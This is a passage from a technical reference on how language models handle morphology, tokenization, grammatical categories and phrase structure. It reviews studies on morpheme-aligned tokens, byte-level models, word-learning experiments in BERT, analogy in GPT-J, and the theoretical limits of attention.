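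The network translated better with subword tokens. On rare words, its accuracy score for English to German was 41.8 percent, compared with 36.8 percent for a network that looked such words up in a dictionary. One version translated "health research institutes" as "Gesundheits|forsch|ungsinstitu|ten," in which one token combines the end of "Forschung" (research) with most of "Institut." Sennrich and colleagues point out that the split "Forschungs|instituten" would be more plausible linguistically, but the translation was still correct.

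### Harris's procedure for finding morphemes

In 1955 Zellig Harris proposed a procedure for finding morphemes in sentences written as sequences of phonemes, the distinctive sounds of a language. After each sound, the linguist counts how many different sounds could come next in any sentence that begins the same way. For "He's" the counts are 9, 14, 29 and 29. The counts are high where a morpheme ends, because almost any sound can begin the next one. Harris used them to split "He's quicker" into "he," "'s," "quick" and "-er." The procedure also made mistakes, such as cutting "silo" in two in "The silo walls were up," because a sentence can also begin with "The sigh."

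Harris's procedure and byte-pair encoding both ignore meaning, but they use different evidence. Harris counted how many different sounds can come next, ignoring how often each one does. In the four-word corpus, only one letter follows "l" or "lo," but "low" can either end or continue with "e," which puts a boundary in "low|er." Harris also counted backward from the end of the word. Only one letter precedes "t" or "st," but two precede "est," which gives "new|est" and "wid|est." These boundaries don't depend on how often each word occurs.

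### Whether morpheme-aligned tokens help

If morphemes are the right units, a model should do better when its tokens match them. Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze (2021), in *Superbizarre Is Not Superb*, tested this on BERT, an early transformer from Google. BERT's tokenizer, a close relative of byte-pair encoding, starts "superbizarre" with the token "superb." Hofmann and colleagues made a second version of BERT that divided words into stems and affixes (prefixes and suffixes), using only tokens that BERT already had. They trained both versions to predict, from a single word, what kind of text it came from. The results are given as F1 scores, which, like the transformer's parsing scores, combine precision (the share of answers that are right) with recall (the share of right answers found).

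| Source of the words | Choice to make | Number of words | Ordinary BERT | BERT with stems and affixes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon reviews | negative or positive | 239,727 | 62.4 | 63.9 |
| Research papers | physics or computer science | 97,410 | 70.0 | 72.3 |
| Reddit | entertainment or discussion | 85,362 | 66.4 | 70.1 |

The errors were often of the "superbizarre" kind. Ordinary BERT split "overseasoned" after "overseas" and "promosque" after "promo." But the second version did better only on words that occurred at most 500 times in the data. On more frequent words, ordinary BERT did as well or better. Hofmann and colleagues explain this with an idea from psycholinguistics, that people either remember the meaning of a complex word or compute it from the parts. A model that has processed "mobilize" thousands of times can store its meaning, even when the word is split into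 "mob," "ili" and "ze." It has to compute the meaning of the rarer "tribalize," and for that it needs "tribal" and "ize." The pieces don't have to be single morphemes ("tribal" isn't one), as long as the cuts fall between morphemes.

Agglutinative languages such as Turkish string together many morphemes with one function each, while fusional languages pack several functions into one ending, as English does with the "-s" of "sleeps." Language models tend to predict agglutinative languages less well, and badly placed token boundaries might do the most harm in them. However, Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, found that tokenizers matched morpheme boundaries more often in agglutinative languages. They checked tokenizers for 22 languages, half of each type, and counted how often a cut fell at one chosen morpheme boundary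 in each word. The rate was 66.3 percent for the agglutinative languages and 53.3 percent for the fusional ones. These scores had no significant relation to the models' perplexity.

Arnett and Bergen attribute the gap to the amount of training data instead. The same content can take up to five times as many bytes in one language as in another, so equal file sizes can mean unequal amounts of information. Among models whose training data was adjusted for this, average perplexity was 143.6 for agglutinative languages and 132.6 for fusional languages, and the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.077).

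Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, dispute every step. The alignment score ignores unnecessary cuts, so a tokenizer that splits "gathered" into eight letters gets the maximum. It also tests just one boundary per word, typically the one between stem and suffix, although long chains of suffixes distinguish agglutinative languages. When Poelman and colleagues tested all boundaries in Finnish words of three or more morphemes, a tokenizer found 37 percent of those after the stem but only 20 percent of those between suffixes. They also object to comparing perplexities between models with different tokenizers and test texts, because predicting a long token is a different task from predicting a short one. I also consider a p-value of 0.077 weak evidence that the gap has gone.

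A follow-up, *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages* (Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor, 2025), addressed the first objection by measuring precision as well as recall. Meta's Llama 3 tokenizer scored 0.45 for recall but 0.12 for precision, and Google's Gemma 3 tokenizer scored 0.35 and 0.12. Alignment explained at most 2.4 percent of the variation in performance on seven tasks, and the relation was slightly negative. The sample leaves out Arabic and Hebrew, which build words by changing the vowels between root consonants, and languages such as Vietnamese that have few affixes.

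To learn how better tokens would affect a given model, researchers have to hold the language fixed and change the tokenizer, because comparisons across languages aren't enough. Experiments of this kind show small gains.

*Preserving Morphemes* (September 2026), a study of Nepali, is the most informative because it compares several ways of splitting words before byte-pair encoding. A grammar-based program called Papaya raised the F1 score for boundaries from 0.218 to 0.859. The models' error, measured in bits per byte of text so that different tokenizers can be compared, fell by 0.9 to 1.6 percent, depending on vocabulary size. Morfessor, which uses no Nepali grammar, did just as well, with 0.4802 bits per byte to Papaya's 0.4809, even though its boundaries before byte-pair encoding had an F1 score of only 0.466, compared with 0.961 for Papaya's. Splitting words beforehand evidently helped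 a little, but the accuracy of the splits hardly mattered.

*Rethinking Tokenization for Rich Morphology* (2025) reports that in Telugu, an agglutinative language of India, the alignment of tokens with morphemes correlates moderately with performance on tasks such as part-of-speech tagging. The choice of tokenization algorithm mattered more. Unigram, which starts with a large vocabulary and prunes it, beat byte-pair encoding in most settings. Unigram tokens also tend to match morphemes better, according to *Evaluating Morphological Plausibility of Subword Tokenization via Statistical Alignment with Morpho-Syntactic Features* (2026), so the effects of alignment and algorithm are hard to separate.

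These results fit the memory explanation. Splitting words at morpheme boundaries helps with words that are too rare for a model to memorize, which make up a small part of most texts. A larger model with more training text can probably memorize more of them, which would shrink the benefit further.

### Tokens that cross spaces

Ordinary byte-pair encoding never merges across a word boundary. *SuperBPE* (2025) drops this restriction partway through building the vocabulary. The tokenizer learns its first 180,000 tokens in the usual way and the remaining 20,000 with merges that can cross word boundaries, so a phrase like "by the way" can become one token. Of two 8-billion-parameter models trained with the same amount of computation, the one with these longer tokens did better on 25 of 30 tasks and needed 27 percent less computation to run.

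This moved tokens further from morphemes, and performance improved. Children often treat frequent word sequences as fixed items, so the improvement should surprise usage-based linguists less than people who expect the morpheme to be the basic unit of processing. But the result concerns computational efficiency and doesn't show that people store the same phrases.

### Models that learn where to cut

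Other designs do without a fixed list of tokens and read bytes. The Byte Latent Transformer, which Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, developed at Meta, groups bytes into "patches" and gives each patch to the main network as a unit. A small model predicts the next byte, and the uncertainty of its prediction decides where the patches end. The measure of uncertainty is entropy:

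H = −Σ *p* · log₂ *p*, summed over all possible next bytes

The entropy H of the next byte is 0 when that byte is certain and 3 bits when eight bytes are equally likely. Long patches cover predictable stretches, so the main network uses less computation there. Pagnoni and colleagues tested models of up to 8 billion parameters and report that this was the first byte-level design to match token-based models at that scale.

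This is much closer to Harris's method than byte-pair encoding is. If the 29 possible next sounds he counted are equally likely, their entropy is about 4.9 bits. *ByteSpan* (2025) draws a similar parallel with models of how learners find words in speech. Elman had already noticed that his recurrent network's prediction errors could serve as a cue to where words begin. *ByteSpan* hypothesizes that units found through uncertainty will match morphemes better than those of byte-pair encoding.

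*Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) introduced H-Net, a model that learns where to split text into chunks. One component gives each byte a probability of starting a new chunk, and training adjusts this component along with the rest of the network. With one level of chunking, H-Net cuts mostly at spaces, so its chunks are mostly written words. With two levels, the first also cuts after the first few characters of a word, and the second assembles larger units such as whole words.

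Those extra cuts don't fall at morpheme boundaries. Vemula and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *What Tokens are Learned when Tokenization is Optimized Jointly with Language Modeling?*, trained small H-Nets on 18 languages and found F1 scores for morpheme alignment below 0.1 in every language. Their networks had only about 3 million parameters, but small size doesn't seem to be the only cause. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) shows a model with 1.3 billion parameters splitting "checking" into "ch" and "ecking." The paper's improved method keeps the word whole, so it still doesn't separate "check" from "-ing."

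Vemula and Krishnamurthy got a very different result from another design, the subword segmental language model. It considers every way of dividing a word and adds up the probabilities:

P(reaping) = P(reap) · P(ing | reap) + P(rea) · P(ping | rea) + …

Training strengthens whichever divisions predict the text best. The model divided the English word "reaping" into "rea" and "ping" at step 2,200 and into "reap" and "ing" by step 2,950. Scores for alignment with morphemes ranged from about 0.26 in Telugu to 0.65 in Hindi, generally above those of byte-pair encoding but often below those of Unigram or Morfessor. In Tamil, the model divided one word correctly early on but later switched to a wrong division, so prediction can improve while morphological accuracy declines. *The Learning Dynamics of Subword Segmentation for Morphologically Diverse Languages* (Meyer and Buys, 2025) also found less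 stable boundaries in isiXhosa, a South African language with long, complex words, than in English or Setswana.

Models of this kind find some morphemes even in small amounts of text. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) reports units such as "-ing" and "-s," and "sand" and "box" as parts of "sandbox," but also misplaced splits such as "playi-ng" and "jumpi-ng." The models' design gives them some help. In Vemula and Krishnamurthy's experiments, units had to stay inside a word and could be at most five characters long. H-Net had no such limits, and in some scripts it produced chunks of 17 or 18 characters. The limits may account for part of the difference.

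Vemula and Krishnamurthy also used the learned divisions to prepare text for small BERT models. Average perplexity in English fell from 9.84 to 3.81, but this may be because shorter tokens are easier to predict one at a time, an objection that Poelman and colleagues raise. On English part-of-speech tagging, byte-pair encoding scored 95.09 with or without the learned divisions.

Byte-level models had not become the norm by August 2026, when *Disentangling Language Modeling and Boundaries* (Haltiuk, 2026) called on researchers to adopt bytes as a shared standard and described separate tokenizers as an obstacle to transferring abilities between models. Engineers can convert a finished model to bytes, but the converted model may keep the old token boundaries. For example, *The Right Byte First* (2026) describes a version of H-Net built around Meta's Llama 3.2, in which the boundary component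 learned from where Llama's tokens began. The paper also mentions a 2026 system by Kumar and colleagues that does bring a grammatical category into the design, using part-of-speech labels to guide its word boundaries.

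## Word vectors and grammatical categories

Most language models learn without part-of-speech labels, yet they put nouns where English requires nouns. The usual explanation, which predates neural networks, is that words of the same class appear in the same contexts, so a record of a word's contexts also indirectly records its class.

### Classes from surroundings

Harris (1954), in *Distributional Structure*, defined the distribution of an element as the sum of all its environments, where an environment is the set of other elements around it, each in a particular position. He argued that people choose words from classes that regularly occur together, in the order in which those classes occur, even though they believe they combine words freely to express what they mean. A linguist can state exactly which classes combine, but can give only a probability that two particular words will occur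 together.

Classes also shorten the description of a language. With 1,000 nouns and 1,000 verbs, a list of which noun can come before which verb has a million entries. A grammar with classes needs 2,000 entries to assign each word to a class, and one more to state that nouns come before verbs.

The invented counts below show how classes can emerge. Each number is how often a word filled the blank in a small collection of text.

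| Word | the __ | a __ | they __ | will __ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cat | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| theory | 6 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| arrive | 0 | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| sleep | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| walk | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each row is a vector, a list of numbers that one can treat as a direction in space. The standard measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cosine(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

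The numerator is the sum of the products of the two rows' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the rows' lengths. Every row has length 10. For "cat" and "theory" the cosine is (48 + 48)/100, or 0.96. For "arrive" and "sleep" it is 0.98, and for "cat" and "sleep" only 0.14. These words fall into two groups, although nobody labeled them as nouns or verbs. "Walk," which is both a noun and a verb, has a cosine of 0.70 with both "cat" and "arrive."

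The table makes "cat" and "theory" look alike because its columns are grammatical words, and the two words have little in common except their grammar. A column for "purred" would distinguish them. Real embeddings combine grammatical information with information about meaning.

Textbooks usually credit this approach to Harris and the British linguist J. R. Firth, who wrote, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps!" Firth (1957), *A Synopsis of Linguistic Theory, 1930-1955*, gives the example of "ass," which keeps company with "you silly" and "don't be such an." Firth was referring to individual words, and treated grammar as a separate level. In "I watched him," the grammatical relation holds between a pronoun, a past-tense verb and another pronoun, whichever words fill those places. Firth also wanted linguists to describe the situation in which people speak, including the participants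 and the objects around them. Brunila and LaViolette (2022), in *What company do words keep?*, conclude from a close reading that Harris and Firth held distinct theories of meaning. A model trained only on text has the kind of evidence Harris used, but lacks most of the information about speakers and their surroundings that Firth wanted linguists to include.

A neural network scores candidates for the next word without building a table of counts. In many designs, each score is the dot product of the candidate's embedding and the network's final vector for the context. Both "cat" and "theory" often follow "the," so training repeatedly shifts their embeddings in a similar direction.

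### From a fixed vector to one that depends on context

A fixed embedding has to serve every use of "walk." The layers of a transformer resolve this by blending in information from other words. Suppose the embedding contains just two numbers, one for how noun-like a word is and one for how verb-like, and that "walk" starts at (0.5, 0.5). In "the walk," attention might give a weight of 0.6 to "walk" and 0.4 to "the," whose contribution is (1, 0) because nouns tend to follow it. The result is

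0.6 · (0.5, 0.5) + 0.4 · (1, 0) = (0.7, 0.3)

In "they walk," a contribution of (0, 1) from "they" would give (0.3, 0.7). Later layers start from these new lists, called contextual embeddings, so they can treat the two uses of "walk" differently. Few of the numbers in a real network can be interpreted this neatly.

A model that reads "the light bag" from left to right can't yet determine at "light" whether the word is an adjective or a noun, and it never revises the vector at that position. It has to combine the two words later, at the position of "bag." BERT, which is trained to fill in blanks, uses the words on both sides and can adjust the vector for "light" itself.

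### Nonsense sentences

To test whether a network uses grammatical categories, researchers have to remove cues from meaning and familiar phrases. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark," a network might predict the plural verb because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. Firth had illustrated grammatical meaning with grammatical but nonsensical sentences such as "My doctor's great grandfather will be singeing the cat's wings." *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) used nonsensical sentences to test recurrent networks.

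For each of four languages, Gulordava and colleagues trained an LSTM, a recurrent network with an improved memory, on Wikipedia text. To test it, they took real sentences from treebanks and replaced every noun, verb, adjective and adverb with a random word of the same category and form. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds." To choose correctly, the network had to give "finds" a higher probability than "find." The table gives the percentage of correct choices; guessing would score 50.

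| Language | LSTM, real sentences | LSTM, nonsense | Counts of five-word sequences, nonsense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italian | 92.1 | 85.5 | 52.8 |
| English | 81.0 | 74.1 | 43.4 |
| Hebrew | 94.7 | 80.8 | 61.7 |
| Russian | 96.1 | 88.8 | 56.8 |

The network was less accurate when it could not rely on meaning, but it was still far more accurate than the program that counted word sequences. Networks with lower perplexity also tended to choose the right form more often, which suggests that grammatical categories help with prediction.

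The evidence has weaknesses that the averages don't show. The English test had only 41 real sentences, of two types. When a clause stood between subject and verb, accuracy fell from 89.6 percent on real sentences to 68.7 percent on nonsense, so the network had apparently relied heavily on meaning. On sentences with two coordinated verbs, accuracy rose from 67.5 to 82.5 percent, perhaps because some of the real ones were ambiguous. "Shuttle" and "honesty" had also appeared many times in the training data, so the experiment shows that the network could use the categories of familiar words in unfamiliar combinations, but not how it would handle a new word.

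### Invented words

A person who hears "I saw a blick" can then say "The blick jumped," although the two sentences share only the new word. Kim and Smolensky (2021), in *Testing for Grammatical Category Abstraction in Neural Language Models*, adapted an experiment with infants to see whether BERT could do the same. For new words, they used two spare tokens in BERT's vocabulary that never occur in its training text. They gave BERT one sentence for each, such as "A *blick* needs two people" and "She *dax* at the group," and trained only the embeddings of the two words. BERT then had to choose between the words in new sentences, such as "The colonel ___ us to a hotel."

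BERT picked the right word 88.1 percent of the time when distinguishing nouns from verbs, and 83.1 percent for nouns and adjectives. Nouns and adverbs were the hardest pair, at 67.3 percent, where guessing would give 50. Since only two embeddings could change, BERT must already have had a noun category that a new word could join. But it needed 51 passes over the two sentences on average, with unusually large adjustments, while an English speaker often needs to hear a new word only once.

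Kim and Smolensky point out that success doesn't prove abstraction. BERT might have placed "blick" next to a single known noun and copied its behavior. If BERT has a real category, a whole region of the embedding space should work, not just one point. Misra and Kim (2023) tested this in *Abstraction via exemplars?*. They reduced the embeddings of known nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs to two dimensions and saw that new words moved toward the known members of their category during training. Then, instead of training new words, they picked random points from the area where, say, known nouns lie, converted them back into full embeddings and assigned them to the words. BERT used these words correctly in 70 to 93 percent of cases, depending on the pair of categories.

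BERT has something like a noun region, whose boundaries come from the nouns in its training data. Misra and Kim see this as a middle position between two theories of how people learn, one in which they form abstract categories and one in which they only store examples and compare new words with them. A network compresses its examples into a record that behaves like a category.

Current models can learn a new word from a prompt without any change to their weights. In one test, Elliot Murphy and colleagues told models to pretend that "glart" can mean a group of alien creatures or the action of pleasing, then asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, weren't sure of the answer, but report that Claude Opus 4.6 gave the intended one, handling the invented word as both noun and verb. Its response added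 that the answer might change if "glart" arranged its subject and object differently from "please." Futrell and Mahowald don't endorse judging models by single prompts, and a model may use different mechanisms to answer questions about grammar than to write sentences.

### New nouns and a new verb

Besides knowing a word's category, speakers know that whatever can be the object of "hit" can be the subject of "was hit," and that the same holds for verbs in general. *How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?* (Wilson, Petty and Frank, 2023) tested these two kinds of knowledge separately on BERT and related models.

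The first experiment introduced two nouns, THAX for a thing that someone sprays or loads and GORX for the place it goes. Each model trained on 12 sentences of one type, such as "I sprayed the THAX onto the door." It then had to place the words in 78 other structures, including "It was the THAX that the GORX was sprayed with." Accuracy ranged from 81.0 percent for RoBERTa to 89.2 percent for BERT.

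The embeddings show how the models managed this. THAX had moved close to words for substances, and GORX close to words for countable objects. Once THAX resembled "paint," the models could use it wherever they would use "paint," without needing general knowledge of how the structures relate.

The second experiment blocked this shortcut with a new verb, BLORKED. Its training sentences all had the form "The … has always BLORKED the …," with six nouns that appeared only as subjects and six only as objects. Wilson and colleagues chose nouns that the models had no clear tendency to use as either subjects or objects, so that BLORKED resembled no existing verb. They imagine a video game in which players can blork only mushrooms, clocks and starfish. Anyone who had heard "I just blorked the mushroom" would expect "The mushroom was just blorked." The figures below are averages for eight models, and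 the examples use the video game's nouns for illustration.

| Type of sentence | Example | Correct placement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active, subject first | The player BLORKED the clock | 71% |
| Active, object first | Which clock has the player BLORKED? | 53% |
| Passive, "by" noun first | Which player was the clock BLORKED by? | 49% |
| Passive, "by" noun last | The clock was BLORKED by the player | 41% |

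Random guessing would score 50 percent. The models did reasonably well when the nouns kept their order around the verb, and worse than guessing when the passive reversed that order. They seem to have learned that players come before BLORKED and clocks after it, which is a rule about word positions.

The models may have classed BLORKED with the English verbs that have no passive (nobody says "Five dollars are cost by the ticket"), which would explain part of this result. But every English verb allows questions like the one in the second row, and there the models did no better than chance. A greater weakness is that nobody ran the experiment on people. The models also date from 2018 and 2019, apart from some later retrainings of BERT, and are tiny by current standards, so the result is weak evidence of what a present-day model would do with BLORKED.

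The same caution about familiar words applies to nonsense sentences. Wilson and colleagues cite work by Karim Lasri and colleagues in which BERT got agreement right in simple nonsense sentences but failed in more complex ones, where a single misleading noun before the verb could cause an error.

### A construction removed from training

The English construction in "a beautiful five days" is odd because "a" normally goes with singular nouns and numbers normally come before adjectives. A model that accepts the phrase may just have memorized examples of the construction. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024) tested this by controlling the models' training data.

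They trained small transformers on a collection of 100 million words, roughly the amount of language a person might meet while growing up. It contained 2,448 examples of the construction, in about 0.02 percent of the utterances. Other models trained on the same collection without those examples. The test compared a good phrase with four faulty versions: "a five beautiful days," "beautiful five days," "a five days" and "a beautiful days." Misra and Mahowald scored each phrase by

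score = (1 / length) · log(P(phrase | preceding words) / P(phrase from word frequencies alone))

which keeps a phrase from winning because its words are common. A model passed an item only if the good phrase beat all four others.

Models trained on the examples passed 70 percent of the items, and models trained without them passed 47 percent. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25 percent by treating the four comparisons as independent coin flips. Ranking the five versions at random would put the good one first 20 percent of the time. That is a fairer baseline, and 47 percent is still well above it. Programs that counted sequences of two or four words passed none.

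In another version, they rewrote the examples in an order English never uses, as in "five beautiful a days." Models trained on that text passed only 37 percent of the items on the fake construction they had read, and about 43 percent on the real one they hadn't. Something else in the text must have favored the real one. To find it, Misra and Mahowald removed other patterns too:

- Phrases like "a few days," and sentences like "Six months is a long time," both treat a plural amount as a single thing. Without them, the unseen construction became 36.5 percent less probable on average.
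- Adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 15 times as often as numbers do. Evening this out also hurt. It hurt the program that counted four-word sequences as well, so this part of the knowledge is fairly shallow.
- Phrases like "the usual forty dollars" look the most similar on the surface, but removing them made almost no difference.

Removing an equally large amount of random text did less damage, so the loss of data can't explain the effect. People reject "a blue five pencils" because "blue" describes each pencil separately, and models trained without any examples of the construction also gave such phrases lower scores.

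Among models trained on examples of the construction, those whose examples contained many different adjectives or nouns generalized better than those whose examples repeated the same few. Usage-based linguists predict this because variety is evidence that a slot in the construction can take new words. Misra and Mahowald add that the main result is also consistent with theories that derive rare structures from common ones.

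Experiments like this one have partly persuaded at least one skeptic. In *Large Language Models*, Müller (2025) denies that language models are theories of language. But he grants that linguists can discover which constructions depend on one another by training a model on any text they choose and testing it at length without fatigue affecting the results. He wants them to check those results on people.

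### Rules and analogies

This research has returned to Harris's question of whether people need a rule in their heads before they can form a new word. English already had "periodic" and "periodicity" when logicians coined "analyticity." A linguist could have written a rule that turns "-ic" into "-icity," but Harris doubted that anyone had to know the rule beforehand, because the logicians could have formed the word on the spot by association with similar words.

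The same issue divided researchers studying the English past tense. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, who built the 1986 network mentioned earlier, gave it no rule for adding "-ed" and argued that a system can behave lawfully without one. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince criticized the model in 1988. They argued that a rule produces regular forms such as "walked," while irregular forms such as "took" come from memory, with some help from analogy.

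The dispute is hard to settle with regular forms, because a rule and an analogy give the same answer when every similar word adds "-ed." *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) therefore examines how English turns adjectives into nouns with "-ity" or "-ness." Adjectives in "-able" mostly take "-ity" and those in "-ish" take "-ness," but those in "-ive" and "-ous" can take either ("sensitivity," "hyperactiveness").

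| | A symbolic rule predicts | Analogy with stored words predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New word, regular class | The class's usual suffix | The same suffix, since the similar words agree |
| New word, mixed class | The suffix of the most reliable rule that fits | The suffix of the most similar stored words |
| Known regular word | Equal confidence for rare and common words | More confidence for common words |

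They built a program of each kind from the training text of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and compared all three on 200 invented adjectives. Each program came in two versions. One counted each distinct word once, and the other counted every occurrence, which gave common words more weight.

For "pepulative," the rule program chose "pepulativity," because its best rule was that words ending in "-tive" take "-ity." The analogy program that counted occurrences chose "pepulativeness," because the nearest words included "manipulativeness," which occurs 1,544 times in the text, compared with 26 for "manipulativity." GPT-J also preferred "pepulativeness."

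On the regular classes, the programs matched GPT-J equally well, as expected. For "-ous," the analogy program that counted occurrences agreed with GPT-J on 70 percent of the words, and the better rule program on 66 percent. For "-ive," the figures were 69 and 66 percent, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. These scores are modest for a choice between two suffixes, so neither program explains GPT-J's choices very well.

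The evidence from known words is stronger. If GPT-J had a rule for "-ish," its preference for "selfishness" wouldn't depend on how often that word appeared in its training data. Yet for every class of adjective and every prompt, GPT-J favored the attested form more strongly when that form was common. The effect was smallest in the most regular classes, where almost no competing forms exist. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J uses no rule for any class, even the regular ones, which would count against the mixed account as a description of GPT-J. The frequency effect shows that GPT-J stores regular forms, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-J lacks a general pattern for "-ish," since a system could combine stored forms with a general pattern.

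People seem to use analogy here too, but they seem to count each different word once, however often it occurs. Hofmann and colleagues asked 22 English speakers about the invented words, and the analogy program that counted this way matched their answers best, with 76 percent agreement for "-ive" and 64 percent for "-ous." GPT-J reached 63 and 50 percent, and GPT-4 only 44 and 40. The comparison between the two models is rough because GPT-4's probabilities weren't available and it had to state its choice in words. GPT-4 is also long out of date. People find a rare word like "precancellation" familiar because they recognize its parts, but GPT-J gave rare words with recognizable parts slightly lower probabilities than other rare words.

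Analogy may work especially well for suffixes because many of these nouns are individually memorable. Two studies from 2026 found broader patterns. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports that models represent grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in clearly separate ways, and that this separation extends beyond any single grammatical phenomenon. Unrelated local analogies would not obviously produce such a general separation.

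*Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) followed transformers as they learned an artificial language. The language had four broad word categories, three of which divided into narrower ones, with further patterns at each level. The transformers began generalizing from the most abstract patterns, whereas a learner relying on individual examples should begin with the narrow ones. But the training set contained every permitted combination of words, so it lacked the very uneven word frequencies that led GPT-J to favor "pepulativeness."

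## How transformers represent phrase structure

To make the verb agree with the right noun in "The keys to the cabinet are," a model has to represent that "keys" is the head of the subject. Identifying "keys" and "cabinet" as nouns isn't enough. Only attention moves information between positions in a transformer, so the subject's number has to reach the verb through attention.

### Attention on one sentence

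For a single position, the formula of Vaswani and colleagues comes down to two steps:

weight of word j = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

new list = Σⱼ (weight of word j) · vⱼ

Here q is the query of the position being updated, and kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value of word j. The model predicts the verb from the list of numbers that represents the last word, "cabinet," so the query comes from that word's position.

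In this invented example, each key has four numbers (d = 4), which stand for noun, determiner, preposition and "inside a prepositional phrase." The query (6, 0, 0, −6) gives the highest score to a noun outside any prepositional phrase. The value is 1 for a plural noun, −1 for a singular noun and 0 for anything else.

| Word | Key | q · k | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
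| The | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.045 | 0 |
| keys | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 6 | 3 | 0.905 | 1 |
| to | (0, 0, 1, 1) | −6 | −3 | 0.002 | 0 |
| the | (0, 1, 0, 1) | −6 | −3 | 0.002 | 0 |
| cabinet | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.045 | −1 |

The result is 0.905 − 0.045 = 0.86, which later layers can turn into a higher score for "are." If the subject were "key," the result would be −0.95.

With the query (6, 0, 0, 0), "keys" and "cabinet" would each get a weight of 0.465, so their values would cancel out and the model would have no basis for choosing a verb. The choice therefore depends on the fourth number in the key vectors, which the attention formula doesn't supply. An earlier layer has to detect that "cabinet" is inside a prepositional phrase, perhaps by using "to." The calculation follows a structure-dependent rule, since none of the numbers refers to a position counted from the left, but the network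 has to learn the structure first.

### Merge

Minimalism's single operation for joining two expressions into one is called Merge:

Merge(the, cabinet) = {the, cabinet}

Merge(to, {the, cabinet}) = {to, {the, cabinet}}

Merge(keys, {to, {the, cabinet}}) = {keys, {to, {the, cabinet}}}

One more step adds the first "the" and completes the subject. (The simplified tree near the start of this reference grouped "the" with "keys" first.) Attention also combines information from several words, but in a very different way.

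| | Merge | Attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Takes in | Exactly two units | Every position the model may draw on |
| Produces | A new unit containing both | A new list at an existing position |
| What happens to the parts | They stay intact | Their values are averaged |
| How often it applies | Without limit | A fixed number of times, once per layer |

After a transformer has processed "The keys to the cabinet," it has five lists of numbers per layer, one for each word and none for the phrase as a whole. Any information about the phrase has to be stored in the lists for its words. The fixed number of layers is a more serious difference from Merge, which can put phrases inside phrases without limit.

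### Nesting without a limit

Mathematicians study nesting with strings of brackets, where "([])" is well formed but "([)]" is not. English has a similar pattern in "The keys that the man has are old." The plural "keys" takes "are," the singular "man" takes "has," and the verbs come in the reverse order of their subjects.

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that a transformer of fixed size can't handle such bracket strings at every length. One proof concerns hard attention, a simplification in which each head puts all its weight on the highest-scoring position. Hahn shows that a small share of the symbols can be fixed so that they attract every head's attention, and the output then depends on only a few of the remaining symbols, however long the string is. If the first fifth of the string is also set to opening brackets and the last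 fifth to closing brackets, the symbols in between still determine whether the string is well formed, but the transformer ignores nearly all of them.

Real transformers use soft attention, which spreads the weight over all positions. In the worked example, each word with a score of 0 received a small share of the weight. With 20 such words and no others besides "keys," the weight on "keys" would fall to about 0.5, and with 200 it would fall to 0.09. Hahn proves more generally that changing one symbol in a string of length n changes the final list by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. But a single distant bracket can determine whether ")" or "]" must come next. In a long enough string, the model can do no better than chance between the two, which is an error of one bit, while a perfect predictor would have no error.

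This proof assumes that small differences between lists stay small. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, point out that layer normalization, a standard step that rescales each list, can magnify these differences. They built transformers that decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, another task from Hahn's proofs. Without layer normalization, the transformers' error approached its worst possible value as strings grew longer, but an idealized version of the step removed the effect of length. Hahn also notes that for any maximum length, somebody could build a transformer that makes no mistakes on strings up to that length.

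Linguists usually write phrase structure as a context-free grammar, a set of rules such as "a noun phrase can consist of a noun phrase and a prepositional phrase." Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Context-free Recognition with Transformers*, explain that if a widely believed conjecture about computational complexity is true, transformers with a fixed number of layers can't recognize every language that such grammars describe. Adding blank tokens to the end of the input gives the network extra working space but doesn't remove this limit. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that fixed-depth transformers with a reasonable number of blanks can solve exactly the problems in a class called TC⁰, which covers computations with a fixed number of parallel steps.

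Jerad and colleagues therefore add repetition, running some of the layers more often for longer inputs. For an input of N tokens, the following amounts are enough, apart from constant factors:

| Type of language | Blank tokens | Blanks for N = 20 | Repetitions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any context-free language | N⁶ | 64,000,000 | log N |
| At most one tree per string | N³ | 8,000 | (log N)² |
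| At most one tree, and at most one phrase inside each phrase | N² | 400 | log N |

This method therefore needs a great deal of computation to handle ambiguity like that in "pancakes or bacon and eggs." The figures are upper limits, and a better method might need less. In experiments, blanks and repetition improved accuracy by 4 to 8 percentage points on the harder languages.

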